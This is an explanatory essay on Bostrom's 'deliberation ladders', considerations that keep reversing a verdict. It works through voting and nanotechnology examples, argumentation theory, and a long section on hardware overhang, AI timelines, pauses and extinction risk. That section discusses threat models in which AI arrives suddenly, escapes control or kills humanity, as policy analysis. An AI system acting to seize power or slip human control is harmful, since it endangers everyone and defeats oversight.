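# Deliberation ladders: when successive considerations keep reversing a verdict, and whether the reversals end

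## What a deliberation ladder is

A deliberation ladder is a chain of considerations about one goal in which each new consideration reverses the verdict of the last. Someone asks whether a goal is worth pursuing and finds a good reason to say yes, then a stronger reason to say no, then a reason to say yes after all, with no obvious last step. The term comes from *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in July 2014 at a conference in Oxford on effective altruism (the project of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible).

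### The voting ladder

Bostrom's opening example is a citizen deciding whether to vote in a national election. At first it seems she should, because her vote helps put the better candidate into office. But one vote is extremely unlikely to change the result, so she would do better to spend the hour on something else. However, a president affects millions of lives, so even a one-in-several-million chance of casting the deciding vote is worth a trip to the polling station.

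Her vote matters only if the election is close, though, and in a close election about half the voters are choosing the wrong candidate. Perhaps the candidates are almost equally good, so it hardly matters who wins, or perhaps typical voters can barely tell which candidate is better, so a vote carries almost no information. Either way, she can stay at home. But she believes she is a much better judge than the typical voter, so she should vote. Psychologists find, however, that almost everybody believes they are above average, and if she is as likely as anyone else to pick the wrong candidate, her vote adds nothing.

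Bostrom's seventh step is that anyone who has reasoned through the first six must be exceptionally astute, so she should vote. The eighth is that someone so astute has more valuable things to do, so she should not vote. The ninth is that her friends will notice her absence and think her disloyal, and she will lose influence she could have used for good ends, so she should vote. The tenth is that standing up for her convictions stimulates discussion, and her friends may think her clever once she explains her reasoning, so she should not vote.

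That makes ten steps and nine reversals. Bostrom asked his listeners not to argue over the details, and some of the steps are weak, such as the observation that everyone in the room had just gone through the same six steps as the astute voter. But the early steps are serious, and each would persuade a reasonable person who had heard only the ones before it.

### The terms, with figures

A consideration is any argument, idea or fact that bears on whether an action or goal is good. Each consideration in a deliberation ladder is a rung. The expected value of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An action's sign is positive if taking it has a higher expected value than not taking it, and negative if lower. A sign flip occurs when a further consideration changes the sign. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability.

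Bostrom gave no figures for his rungs, so the ones here are invented to illustrate the calculation. Suppose the voter has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election, the better candidate is worth $100 to each of fifty million people, or $5 billion in all, and the hour costs her $30. If she is certain which candidate is better, the expected benefit of voting is $5 billion divided by ten million, or $500. Subtracting the $30 leaves an expected gain of $470.

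If she is unsure, call her credence that she has picked the better candidate *p*. A deciding vote for the worse candidate loses as much as a deciding vote for the better one gains, so the $500 shrinks to $500 × (2*p* − 1). At a credence of 0.6 that comes to $100, and at 0.5 to nothing. The first rung involves no arithmetic. The other nine might go like this:

| Rung | What changes | Expected value of voting | Verdict |
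|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Chance of deciding the election treated as zero | −$30 | Stay home |
| 3 | Chance of one in ten million, stakes of $5 billion | +$470 | Vote |
| 4 | Credence in her choice of candidate falls to 0.5 | −$30 | Stay home |
| 5 | Credence rises to 0.6 | +$70 | Vote |
| 6 | Credence falls to 0.5 | −$30 | Stay home |
| 7 | Credence rises to 0.6 | +$70 | Vote |
| 8 | Her hour is worth $200, not $30 | −$100 | Stay home |
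| 9 | Staying home loses her influence worth $150 | +$50 | Vote |
| 10 | Staying home gains her influence worth $50 instead | −$150 | Stay home |

The verdict column doesn't show how close each decision is. It lists "vote" for both +$470 and +$50, though a much smaller objection would overturn the latter. In rungs four to seven, which look like a disagreement about human nature, the verdict depends on whether her credence is above or below 0.53, the point at which the expected benefit equals the cost of the hour.

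### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom bases his definition on his older idea of a crucial consideration, which is one that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct one's efforts, rather than only adjust it. He gives the example of a hiker who has been carefully refining her route by compass, then finds that the magnet has come loose and her readings were all meaningless.

A deliberation ladder, in his account, is a sequence of crucial considerations that concern the same high-level subgoal and push in opposing directions. A subgoal is an intermediate aim, such as more funding for a technology, that seems to serve the reasoner's standard of value. For most of the talk, that standard is utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. The standard stays fixed while the subgoal looks good, then bad, then good again, so a change of mind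 that comes from a change of values is not part of a ladder.

*Crucial consideration*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a shorter example. A person gives up animal products because of how factory farms treat animals. She then encounters the "logic of the larder", the argument that demand for meat brings into existence animals that would otherwise never have lived, and starts eating meat again. Later she concludes that farm animals' lives contain more suffering than good, so creating more of them makes things worse, and she becomes vegan again. Her diet is the same as on the first rung, but her reason is new. She still accepts that demand for meat brings more animals into existence, but now thinks this is a reason not to eat it.

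### The nanotechnology ladder

The other ladder in Bostrom's talk is about technology policy. Eric Drexler (2006) had already worked through several of its steps in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his 1986 book on machines that would build things with atomic precision. Bostrom discusses nanotechnology in the talk but writes "X-Tech" on his slides, because the same ladder fits other technologies that could bring large benefits and large dangers.

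Nanotechnology should be funded because it has uses in medicine, manufacturing and clean energy. But it might also make new weapons of mass destruction possible and so pose an existential risk, meaning a threat of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so it should not be funded. Yet if the technology is possible at all, somebody will almost certainly develop it, and if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will get there first, so it should be funded after all. But the responsible countries are already ahead, and more money would only bring the technology sooner and leave less time to prepare, so there should be no additional funding.

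The fifth rung, the cleverest, is that we should push for nanotechnology as hard as possible because this would give us more time to prepare for its dangers. Hardly anyone is preparing now, and on this argument nobody will until a massive project to build it is under way. A project that starts earlier takes longer because it starts from a lower technological base. If a project begun today would take thirty years, and one begun twenty years from now would take only fifteen, starting today would bring the technology five years sooner, which is the fourth rung's objection, but it would also allow thirty years of serious preparation instead of fifteen.

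The sixth rung is that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) or ubiquitous surveillance might arrive before nanotechnology and remove or reduce its dangers. Nanotechnology would not reduce theirs, which humanity would have to face in any case. It is therefore better for nanotechnology to come last, so people should oppose the extra funding. The seventh rung is that if a small group opposed the funding, researchers in the field would dislike it and other scientists might think it anti-science. The group would lose the cooperation it needs for more specific work, such as getting safeguards added, where its chances are far better than with national budgets. It should therefore not oppose the funding.

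Bostrom credits Drexler's book for the fifth rung and part of the seventh, but the third is in the book as well. Drexler argues that a popular movement can halt research only where the people hold power, so its greatest success would be to hand the lead to a more repressive state. He adds that the attempt would alienate researchers who share the movement's worries. He settled on the view that activists should press for selective delay to guide the advance, not halt it, and did not pursue further reversals.

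The fifth rung depends on three claims: that preparation waits for a project, that an earlier start means a longer project, and that longer preparation lowers the risk. A reasoner who gives each claim a credence of 0.8 and treats them as independent should have a credence of only about 0.51 that all three are true. Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who wrote the foreword to Drexler's book, compares looking far ahead to building a tall, slender tower of reasoning. He asks for several supports under each important step before anyone starts on the next, but the fifth rung has only one support per step.

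The seventh rung has a different weakness, because it addresses a different question from the sixth. The sixth concerns whether less funding for nanotechnology would be better, and the seventh whether a small group should campaign for less. Someone can accept both, and Bostrom apparently does, since later in the talk he lists nanotechnology among the things he would tentatively like to see progress more slowly. A positive or negative verdict applies to a particular action, and part of what looks like a reversal here is a change in the action being judged.

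The sixth rung's central premise, that the defence against nanotechnology has to come from greater-than-human intelligence, can also support the opposite verdict. Foresight Institute's *Fictional polymaths debate destructive nanotech* reproduces the closing lines of an imaginary debate, set in 2050, that Bostrom had written earlier. There the same premise leads to the conclusion that slowing down would only increase the danger and that humanity should press on with all possible speed. Because the lines are fiction, they need not be Bostrom's own view at the time. The argument seems to assume that all technologies speed up or slow down together. If the pace of each can be set separately, the same premise becomes a reason to hold one of them back.

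### No sign of a last rung

Bostrom does not claim to have reached the top of either ladder. His slides leave an eleventh line open for voting and an eighth for nanotechnology. He says there is no reason to think the voting ladder would stop at the tenth rung, "it's just that we ran out of steam at this point". He also asks how much reason anyone has to accept the conclusion they happen to have reached.

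Having no reason to think that a ladder stops, as in this remark, does not give us a reason to think that it goes on. Bostrom also picked these two examples because they reverse so often, so we can't use them to estimate how often considerations in general reverse a verdict.

He does offer some guesses about where ladders are common and why. Billions of people have tried to live a good ordinary life, and their successes and failures have taught everyone else the basics. Nobody has that kind of feedback on how to improve the next billion years, where most of what a utilitarian cares about lies. The utilitarian goal is also hard to define precisely if the universe might be infinite. Humanity may be near a turning point in its history, close enough to see some of what will shape the future but too far away to see what to do about it. And thinkers may only recently have found the tools for discovering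 crucial considerations, and may still be working through the first ones they found. If new tools are the main cause, the reversals should become rarer as there are fewer considerations left to find, whereas a lack of feedback could keep producing them indefinitely.

### What it would mean for a ladder to converge

Asking whether a deliberation ladder converges can mean asking any of three questions, which can have different answers: whether the verdict stops flipping, whether the estimate of expected value settles on a number, and whether the reasoner can tell that it has settled.

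Suppose that a reasoner, Ana, writes down her estimate of an action's value after each rung, in arbitrary units, and gets

+8, −5, +3, +4, +2, +4, +2, …

with the last two figures alternating for ever. Her verdict flips twice and then stays positive from the third rung on, but her estimate never settles on a number. The opposite can happen too. In the sequence +1, −½, +¼, −⅛, and so on, the estimate settles on zero while the verdict flips at every single rung. Zero is the only number for which this is possible. If the estimates settle on +3, say, then from some rung on they all lie within 1 of it, and all of those are positive. The exception is also fairly harmless, because as the estimates shrink towards zero it matters less and less which option the reasoner takes.

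A verdict can stop flipping without the reasoner being able to know that it has. Suppose a second reasoner, Ben, works on a different problem and gets the same first seven estimates as Ana. In both cases the verdict flips twice early on, and the last five estimates are all positive. Ben's eighth estimate is −6, which reverses his verdict, while Ana's has settled for good. Nothing in their records after seven rungs distinguishes the two cases.

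Ana needs information from outside her record. If she had a guarantee that all the considerations she has not yet found could together move her estimate by no more than 1, her estimate of +2 would be safe. Without a guarantee, she could use a track record. If one in five ladders that looked like hers at the seventh rung went on to flip again, both she and Ben should have a credence of 0.8 that their verdicts will hold, which would be reasonable for Ben even though he would be wrong.

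Deliberation can also end because the person gives up, which is easy to mistake for convergence. Bostrom's voter stops at the tenth rung because nobody supplied an eleventh. People who have to act will nearly always stop this way, just as the chess player in Bostrom's comparison must stop calculating and judge the position on the board. For any deliberation ladder, we therefore need to ask whether the reversals end and how much a verdict is worth before they do.

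## How one consideration reverses another

Whether the reversals on a ladder end depends partly on how each new rung affects the earlier ones. An outweighing rung leaves the earlier reasons intact but adds a stronger one on the other side. An undercutting rung removes the support an earlier reason gave. A new-scale rung reveals consequences so much larger than those already counted that the earlier reasons, though still true, hardly matter.

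The distinction between outweighing and undercutting comes from the study of defeasible reasoning, whose conclusions can be overturned by further information. In *Justification and Defeat*, the philosopher John Pollock (1994) describes two kinds of "defeater". A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the original reason supports the conclusion. For example, an object's looking red is a reason to believe it is red. Learning that red lights are shining on it undercuts this reason without giving any reason to think the object isn't red, since red things look red in red light too.

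An outweighing rung is a rebutting defeater that is stronger than the reasons it opposes, applied to an action instead of a belief. The change from belief to action affects how reasons combine. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, doubts that separate reasons for a belief add up, but thinks something like addition holds for actions, so two independent reasons for doing something normally justify it better than either would alone.

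Bostrom's hiker, whose compass magnet had come loose, is a pure case of undercutting. Her readings are worthless, but that is no reason to walk the opposite way. An undercutting consideration can reverse a verdict only if there was already a reason for the opposite verdict. In the voting ladder, that reason is the hour voting takes. A voter who loses her reason to vote stays at home to save the hour, and if voting took no time she would be indifferent.

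Bostrom suggests insects as an example of a new scale. If insects are sentient, there are so many of them that a policy's effect on them might matter more than its effect on people (he doesn't claim that it does). Suppose a policy brings people 1,000 units of well-being and would deprive insects of a million units if they can suffer. With a credence of 1% that they can, the expected loss is 10,000 units, so the policy looks bad. To reverse this, a further benefit to people would have to be more than nine times as large as the one already counted. Lowering the credence would reverse it much more easily, because the policy looks good at any credence below one in a thousand. Few people could say with any confidence whether their credence in insect suffering is above or below that.

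Arithmetically, a new-scale rung is just a very large outweighing rung. It deserves its own name because usually only another consideration on the same scale or a change in a small probability can reverse it later.

### Sorting the voting ladder

Most rungs of the voting ladder fit one of these descriptions. The second, that one vote almost certainly won't change the result, is undercutting, because it breaks the connection between casting a vote and getting the better candidate elected. The third, that a president affects millions of lives, reveals a new scale. In the invented figures used earlier, it multiplies the same tiny chance by $5 billion, which makes the $30 cost of the hour look small. The sixth, that almost everybody believes they are above average, is undercutting in the same way as the red light, because the voter would feel like a good judge whether or not she was one. The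 eighth, that someone so astute has better things to do, is outweighing, because it raises the value of her hour without changing the value of her vote.

The tenth rung is harder to classify, because Bostrom's wording fits two readings that give different verdicts. The ninth rung put voting $50 ahead, because the voter would lose $150 worth of influence with her friends by staying at home. The tenth adds a possible gain of $50 from their admiration. If she would offend some friends and impress others, both the loss and the gain count. The tenth rung is then an attempt to outweigh the ninth, and it leaves her exactly indifferent. If the same friends would be offended at first but later come to admire her, the $150 loss disappears, and staying at home comes out $150 ahead.

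The vegan's return to her original diet is similarly mixed, because it removes a reason and adds its opposite in one step.

### Chains in which each argument defeats the last

If every rung works by outweighing, the verdict depends on the sum of the reasons' weights. Reasons worth +10, −14, +9 and −3 give running totals of +10, −4, +5 and +2. The last objection may be sound, but it is too small to reverse the verdict, and the final total would be +2 in any order. If each rung instead defeats the one before it, the weights don't matter, and the verdict depends only on whether the number of rungs is odd or even.

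The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung developed the standard theory of such cases in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). He wanted to make precise the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". His theory, abstract argumentation, leaves out the content and strength of arguments and uses only a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which.

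The most cautious of Dung's procedures, which produces what he calls the grounded extension, works in rounds. It first accepts every argument that has no attacker and rejects whatever those arguments attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and continues until a round changes nothing. An accepted argument that defeats an objection reinstates the argument the objection attacked.

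Part of the voting ladder has this form. Argument A is that the voter should vote because she can tell which candidate is better and the stakes are high. B, which attacks A, is that about half the voters in a close election are wrong, so a voter's judgement is almost no evidence of which candidate is better. C, which attacks B, is that she is a much better judge than the typical voter. D, which attacks C, is that almost everybody thinks that about themselves.

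If B attacks A and nothing attacks B, we accept B and reject A. If C then attacks B, we accept C and reject B, so we accept A again. If D attacks C, we accept D and reject C, so we accept B and reject A once more. We therefore accept A whenever the chain has an odd number of arguments. Dung proves that a framework has exactly one solution if it contains no endless sequence of attackers, and that his cautious and bolder procedures then agree on it. A finite chain therefore always has a definite verdict, but it is the one that the latest argument supports.

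The invented dollar figures for rungs four to seven followed the same pattern, and a thousand more rungs about whether the voter can trust her own judgement could keep alternating between −$30 and +$70.

Now suppose the chain never ends, so that every argument has an attacker. The cautious procedure starts from arguments that have no attacker, so it accepts nothing. Dung also defines a stable extension, a set of arguments that don't attack one another but do attack every argument outside the set. The endless chain has two stable extensions, the odd-numbered arguments and the even-numbered ones. A reasoner votes if she adopts the odd set and stays at home if she adopts the even set.

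If two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining, Pollock thinks we should believe neither. But he treats the question of what to do separately. Someone who can't decide between two equally good picnic sites should pick one at random, whereas a doctor who can't decide between two diseases may do better to treat neither if the wrong treatment would be dangerous. The evidence is tied in both cases, but a mistake could do much more harm in the second, and the size of that harm matters when someone has to act.

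### Letting the strength of an argument vary

Dung's alternation depends on treating defeat as all or nothing. *A logic-based theory of deductive arguments* (Besnard and Hunter, 2001) proposed a function called the categoriser, which gives every argument a strength between 0 and 1. An argument's strength is 1 divided by (1 + the total strength of its attackers), so an argument with no attackers has a strength of 1.

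Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex (2011), in *Graduality in Argumentation*, worked out how the strength of an argument A changes as a chain grows, with each new argument attacking the one before it. An unattacked argument has a strength of 1, and an attacked one has a strength of 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is its attacker's strength. A therefore starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 when B attacks it. C then reduces B to 0.5, so A recovers to 0.667. A fourth argument, D, lowers A to 0.6, and a fifth raises it to 0.625. As the chain grows, A's strength approaches (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, the positive solution of *s* = 1/(1 + *s*). Near this limit, each new argument moves A's strength only about 38% as far as the previous one, and in the opposite direction. By the twentieth argument, the changes are negligible.

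The strengths appear to converge, but we still need a rule for turning them into verdicts. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex mention two. Under the simpler one, we accept every argument with a strength above 0.5. In the endless chain every argument has a strength of 0.618, so we would accept all of them, including both A and its attacker B. Under the other rule, we accept an argument when it is stronger than each of its attackers. With three arguments A beats B by 0.667 to 0.5, with four it loses by 0.6 to 0.667, and with five it wins by 0.625 to 0.6, so the verdict still alternates between odd and even numbers of arguments, though by narrower margins.

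These strengths also aren't probabilities. An argument nobody has attacked yet gets a strength of 1, however weak it is, because the formula uses only its position in the chain. And if C is the last argument, A has a strength of 0.667 and B has 0.5. A and B can't both succeed, so their probabilities of succeeding can't add up to more than 1, but these strengths add up to 1.167. So if a voter multiplied her $500 by 0.667, the result would be meaningless.

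Pollock's degrees of justification aren't probabilities either, for a different reason. A hundred independent premises, each with a probability of 0.99, have a probability of only 0.37 of all being true, yet an engineer will still rely on a hundred measurements to calculate the size of a girder. Pollock concludes that an argument is as strong as its weakest link. By that standard, the case for rushing into nanotechnology, which needs three claims that each had a credence of 0.8, would have a strength of 0.8. That may be a reasonable test of whether a belief is justified, but to calculate an expected value we need the probability that all three claims are true, which is 0.51.

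### Is the graded rule only a convention?

The best argument for grading is that defeat can be partial. Pollock once held that a defeater weaker than its target has no effect on it, but examples about lotteries changed his mind. If a ticket has a one in a million chance of winning and nine other tickets share the rest of the probability equally, we can safely conclude that it will lose. If a ticket with the same chance is placed among 9,999 others, Pollock thinks this conclusion is less well justified, because each of the other tickets is now very unlikely to win too. One could doubt that everyone will share this intuition, since the ticket's chance of losing is 0.999999 in both lotteries.

 

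If the person who reports the red lights is often wrong, for example, the object's red appearance is still some evidence that it is red.

So partial defeat is real, but the categoriser isn't the only rule that allows for it. Pollock's own rule subtracts the defeater's strength from the argument's, stopping at zero. If every argument in a chain starts with a strength of 1, A's strength runs 1, 0, 1, 0 for ever as arguments are added. If each new argument starts with half the strength of the one before, A's strength runs 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and approaches 0.667. The oscillation dies out in the second case because the objections get weaker, which may or may not be true of a particular ladder.

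The categoriser also gives odd results when an answer to an objection is conclusive. Suppose someone reports red lights, and we check and find that the bulbs are white. Our original reason to think the object red should regain its full strength, but the categoriser gives it only 0.667. It even gives an argument with three objections, all refuted, a strength of 0.4, lower than the 0.5 it gives an argument with one unanswered objection. In *A Comparative Study of Ranking-based Semantics for Abstract Argumentation*, Bonzon, Delobelle and colleagues (2016) include the principle that the categoriser violates here in a list of many that such rules might satisfy. They treat none as compulsory and show that some are incompatible with each other.

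Bonzon and colleagues also compare a rule called the "simple product", which sets an argument's strength in a chain at (1 − its attacker's strength)/(1 + ε), where ε is a small positive number. A's strength then approaches 1/(2 + ε), which is always below 0.5, whereas the categoriser's limit is above 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.5, the two rules give opposite verdicts on the same endless chain. Giving each argument its own starting weight still involves a choice, because *Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation* (2021) points out that there is no standard way to derive the weights from the arguments themselves.

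The simple product can be read as a probability, though. Suppose each argument is sound with probability *q*, independently of the others, and succeeds if it is sound and its attacker fails. Its probability of success is then *q* × (1 − its attacker's probability of success), which is the simple product rule with *q* = 1/(1 + ε). The last column of this table uses *q* = 0.8.

| Arguments in the chain | All-or-nothing defeat | Categoriser | Subtraction, equal strengths | Probability that A succeeds |
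|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept A | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Reject A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 3 | Accept A | 0.667 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Reject A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 5 | Accept A | 0.625 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 6 | Reject A | 0.615 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Limit | None | 0.618 | None | 0.44 |

From the tenth argument on, the probability stays below one half. Each new argument changes it by 0.8 times as much as the one before, because a distant argument affects A only if every argument in between is sound. If *q* were 1, the changes would not shrink and the all-or-nothing alternation would return. Uncertainty about the arguments is therefore a good reason to expect later rungs in a chain of defeat to matter less, but not to expect the value 0.618, which comes from the categoriser's formula.

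Real ladders mix chains of defeat with reasons that add together, so a reasoner has to work out which reasons survive and then add them. On the tenth rung of the voting ladder, if the friends change their minds, the surviving reasons are $100 for the vote, −$200 for the hour and −$50 for the admiration she would give up by voting, a total of −$150. Another undercutting argument against her judgement would remove the $100, and she would still stay at home. An argument that brought the value of her hour back down to $30 would make voting the better choice by $20.

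## The ladder on faster computer hardware

In his 2014 talk, Bostrom also asks whether we should want computer hardware to improve faster or more slowly. He asks the same about synthetic biology and economic growth, among other things, and sets aside whether anyone could change them. He is looking for "signposts", quantities that people can recognise from a distance and whose sign, meaning whether more is good or bad, they have strong reason to be sure of. Progress in hardware is easy to recognise, because each generation of chips does more computation per dollar, but it is much harder to be sure whether faster progress is good or bad.

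The question is whether hardware progress should be faster or slower, if one could change only its pace and people put as much deliberate effort into AI software and AI safety as before. The effects of the hardware change still count, including any change in when AI arrives. The standard of value is impersonal, meaning that people who might live in the future count as much as people alive now, so an existential catastrophe is far worse than a delay.

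### The case for slower hardware

At first, faster hardware seems better, because cheaper computation helps scientists, doctors and almost everyone else, and past gains had effects that few people foresaw. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes from an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises what he writes about hardware in chapter 14. He gives the example that better hardware made possible the internet, which contributed a great deal to work like his own. But he suspects that hardware is already good enough for many of the uses that help people communicate and deliberate. The notes object that people in the 1800s or the 1960s could have thought the same about their machines. That is a fair objection, but the case for slower hardware only requires the remaining benefits to be smaller than the effects on AI.

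Those effects reverse the verdict because they raise the stakes to a new scale. Bostrom's best guess in the talk is that we want slower hardware progress. The first of his two reasons is that faster computers would probably bring AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare for a transition that might end in human extinction.

This assumes that preparation is useful while everyone waits. OpenAI's 2023 strategy statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, gives some reason to doubt that, since the company reports that its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. Suppose each year of preparation removes 3% of the remaining risk before capable systems exist, and 30% once researchers have one to study. Losing five early years would then mean missing a 14% reduction in risk, about half of what one later year would achieve. This reply weakens Bostrom's reason but doesn't reverse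 it, because faster hardware takes away early years without adding later ones.

His other reason is that faster computers might lower the skill needed to build AI. With a ridiculously large amount of computing power, he says, people might build AI without really knowing what they are doing. Hardware and software can partly replace each other, because an inefficient algorithm on an enormous computer may perform as well as a clever one on a small computer.

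Suppose human-level AI requires twenty doublings of overall performance, which can come from hardware or algorithms. If each contributes one doubling every two years, AI arrives in twenty years. If hardware slows to one doubling every three years, AI arrives in twenty-four years, so researchers have four more years and have to find twelve doublings' worth of better algorithms instead of ten.

Bostrom's second reason rests on the unstated premise that what researchers learn makes AI safer. But a researcher can learn how to train a system on a quarter of the chips without learning anything about what the system will do, so this reason seems weaker than his first. It also isn't a reversal, since it too supports slower hardware.

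### Hardware overhang

Chapter 14 adds a third effect, hardware overhang, which people have debated publicly for longer than the other two. An overhang exists when more computing power is available than present AI methods use, so that a new method could bring a sudden jump in capability. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg discussed it at a conference in Munich in October 2010. Their paper *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) took up an older argument that once processing power to match the human brain is cheap, software to match the human mind will probably follow within two decades.

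Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) gives the gist of their reply. If hardware is the main obstacle to AI, the first human-level system will use about as much computing power as its builders can afford. They can't run many copies of it, and its further growth depends on the supply of new hardware. If software is the main obstacle, hardware will have improved beyond what such a system needs by the time somebody finds the right algorithm, so the builders can run many copies, or much faster ones, almost at once. Sandberg concludes that AI arriving early would probably develop gradually, while AI arriving late would develop very suddenly.

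To see what this implies for the pace of hardware, suppose that an affordable computer must double in power five more times before it is powerful enough for human-level AI, and that AI arrives as soon as both the hardware and the software are ready.

| Pace of hardware | Software ready in year 6 | Software ready in year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | AI in year 10, no overhang | AI in year 20, 32 times the hardware needed |
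| Doubles every three years | AI in year 15, no overhang | AI in year 20, about 3 times the hardware needed |

Slower hardware gives five more years if hardware is the obstacle, and it shrinks the overhang to a tenth of its size if software is. So someone who has no idea which is the obstacle can still favour slower hardware.

The overhang, which people usually present as a reversal, bears on how fast AI research should go if hardware keeps improving. Someone who wanted AI to come slowly learns that a slower pace makes the eventual jump larger, and concludes that AI researchers should hurry. In the right-hand column, having the software ready in year 14 instead of year 20 would cut the overhang from 32-fold to fourfold but leave six fewer years to prepare. This is no reason to want hardware to improve faster, and slowing the hardware would shrink the overhang without reducing preparation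 time.

Sandberg considered both remedies. He suggested removing the software limits on AI early, though he thought this would presumably be very hard. He also mentioned "perhaps even deliberate slowing of Moore's law", the long-running trend towards cheaper computing power, but asked who would want to do that.

According to the reading-group notes, Bostrom sees some benefit in a larger overhang, because a faster explosion of machine intelligence would make a singleton (a single agency able to make the world's most important decisions) more likely. But he thinks people would also have less chance to respond during the transition or to limit the hardware an AI could get hold of. Small projects, which he expects to care less about safety, would be more likely to develop machine intelligence first. He concludes that more hardware is bad on balance.

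### The overhang as a reason to hurry

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the overhang in February 2023 to argue for building AI sooner. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* quotes his claim that shorter timelines are more likely to bring a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". A timeline is the time until AI matches people generally, and a takeoff is the transition from that AI to far more powerful successors. Altman thought a slow takeoff would give people more time to learn from experience how to make AI safe.

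Readers disagreed about what Altman meant. In the online discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, one commenter pointed out that developers could still spend much more on computing power, so if AI arrived very soon, there would be a large overhang of spare hardware. Another thought Altman was imagining a world where people stop working on AI for ten years and then start again with much better computers.

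AI could arrive after ten years of steady work or after a ten-year halt followed by a quick success, but unused improvements pile up only during the halt. Altman's argument is plausible as a warning against the halt, but it doesn't show that steady work should go faster.

OpenAI's statement also contains a tension. It proposes that the most advanced AI projects should at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models. If chip production kept growing under such an agreement, the gap between existing hardware and hardware in use would widen. That may be worth accepting, but Altman gave this same gap as a reason to hurry.

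The best-known objection came when Altman later set out to raise money for chip manufacturing. Critics asked why anyone worried about an overhang would want more chips. In a later comment under *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, the Obsolete article's author put the computing deals OpenAI had secured in 2025 at up to $1.5 trillion.

The conduct matters here because it affects the result, though insincerity alone doesn't make an argument invalid. If computing power doubles every two years, AI that is built two years earlier arrives when there is half as much of it. A campaign that doubles the supply of chips cancels this benefit and leaves only the disadvantage of having two fewer years to prepare.

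One possible defence is that chips in constant use don't add to an overhang. But if training an AI takes more computing power than running it, hardware becomes available as soon as training ends. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone, make this point in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose a developer trains a system on 100,000 chips and each copy needs ten chips to run. The developer can then run 10,000 copies the next day, even though no chip was ever idle, so hurrying doesn't prevent this kind of overhang.

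Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI's abilities would grow steadily if computing power did. A system using a large fraction of the world's computing power might be just clever enough to invent far more efficient algorithms. They point out that a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses about as much as a large light bulb, so the room for improvement looks enormous. If they are right, AI could improve suddenly even without spare hardware.

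### Pausing AI while chips improve

The same argument has returned in the debate about whether governments should pause AI development. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists fourteen ways a pause could backfire, including an overhang. If hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, its end could bring explosive advances, which would be riskier than steady progress, and people would have had no practice living with weaker systems. In his more extreme version, the pause lasts until dangerous AI can run on consumer hardware, where nobody can govern it.

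The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. Suppose hardware and algorithms each double in efficiency every two years, and governments forbid large training runs for four years but nothing else. When the pause ends, developers can train with sixteen times as much effective computing power as before. If a treaty also stopped progress in hardware, the factor would be four, and if it stopped progress in algorithms too, there would be no jump. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose covers both computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms, so the overhang objection largely doesn't apply to it. But it requires much more enforcement, and Bostrom includes the dangers of a strong enforcement apparatus among his fourteen.

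Even the sixteenfold jump is a weaker objection to pausing than it seems. Developers who never paused would have reached the same level on the same date, so the pause doesn't put the world ahead of where it would have been. It gives the world four more years with weaker AI, followed by a sudden change instead of a gradual one. Such a pause does harm only if four years of gradual experience are worth more than four years of additional preparation. The size of the jump also depends heavily on the length of the pause. At the same rates, six months would produce an increase of about 40%, and ten years would produce roughly a thousandfold increase.

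Data centres might grow more slowly during a pause on training, because training is one of the main reasons to build them. But serving existing models to paying customers also takes chips, and companies could switch those chips to training once the pause ended. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looked at hardware overhang in other technologies, but that history may not be much help. A reader commented that the bottleneck for many of those technologies was probably research into the technology itself. For AI it might be computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

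### Dangers that AI might avert

Bostrom admits that his case for slower hardware is not conclusive. If humanity were about to go extinct from another cause, such as nanotechnology, it might be better to "try the AI wildcard as soon as possible". This is an outweighing rung because faster hardware still leaves less time to prepare for AI, but it also shortens the time people spend facing other dangers without AI's help.

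Suppose that AI would carry a 10% risk of extinction if it came today, that each year of preparation removes 2% of the remaining risk, and that surviving the arrival of AI would end the other extinction risks. Waiting a year then lowers the AI risk by 0.2 percentage points. This improves our overall odds of survival if the risk of extinction from everything else is below about 0.22% per year. We should therefore want slower hardware if that other risk is 0.1% per year, but faster hardware if it is 0.5%.

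Nobody has measured any of these numbers. Kenzi Amodei, whose disagreements with the chapter appear in *Superintelligence 27*, tries to estimate them indirectly. We can detect about 10²² stars, yet we see no sign of any alien civilisation. So at least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely hard to get past, and people call this step the Great Filter. If it still lies ahead of us, something will probably stop us too. That is unlikely to be a runaway AI, because an AI that spread across the universe would be as visible as the civilisation that built it. On this argument, we should worry less about AI and more about whatever might come before it.

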